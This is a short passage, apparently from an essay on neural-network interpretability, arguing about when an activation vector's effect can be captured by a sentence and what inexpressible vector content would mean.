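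If a sentence can replace a vector and preserve its whole effect, the sentence probably gives the vector's content. If a vector from an unrelated question works just as well, the original had no content specific to its question. The hard case would be a vector that had consistent effects on many tasks, but whose effects even very long descriptions failed to reproduce. A defender of the expressibility version could still coin a word for its content but, as with "grue days", people would need the network to determine when the word applied.
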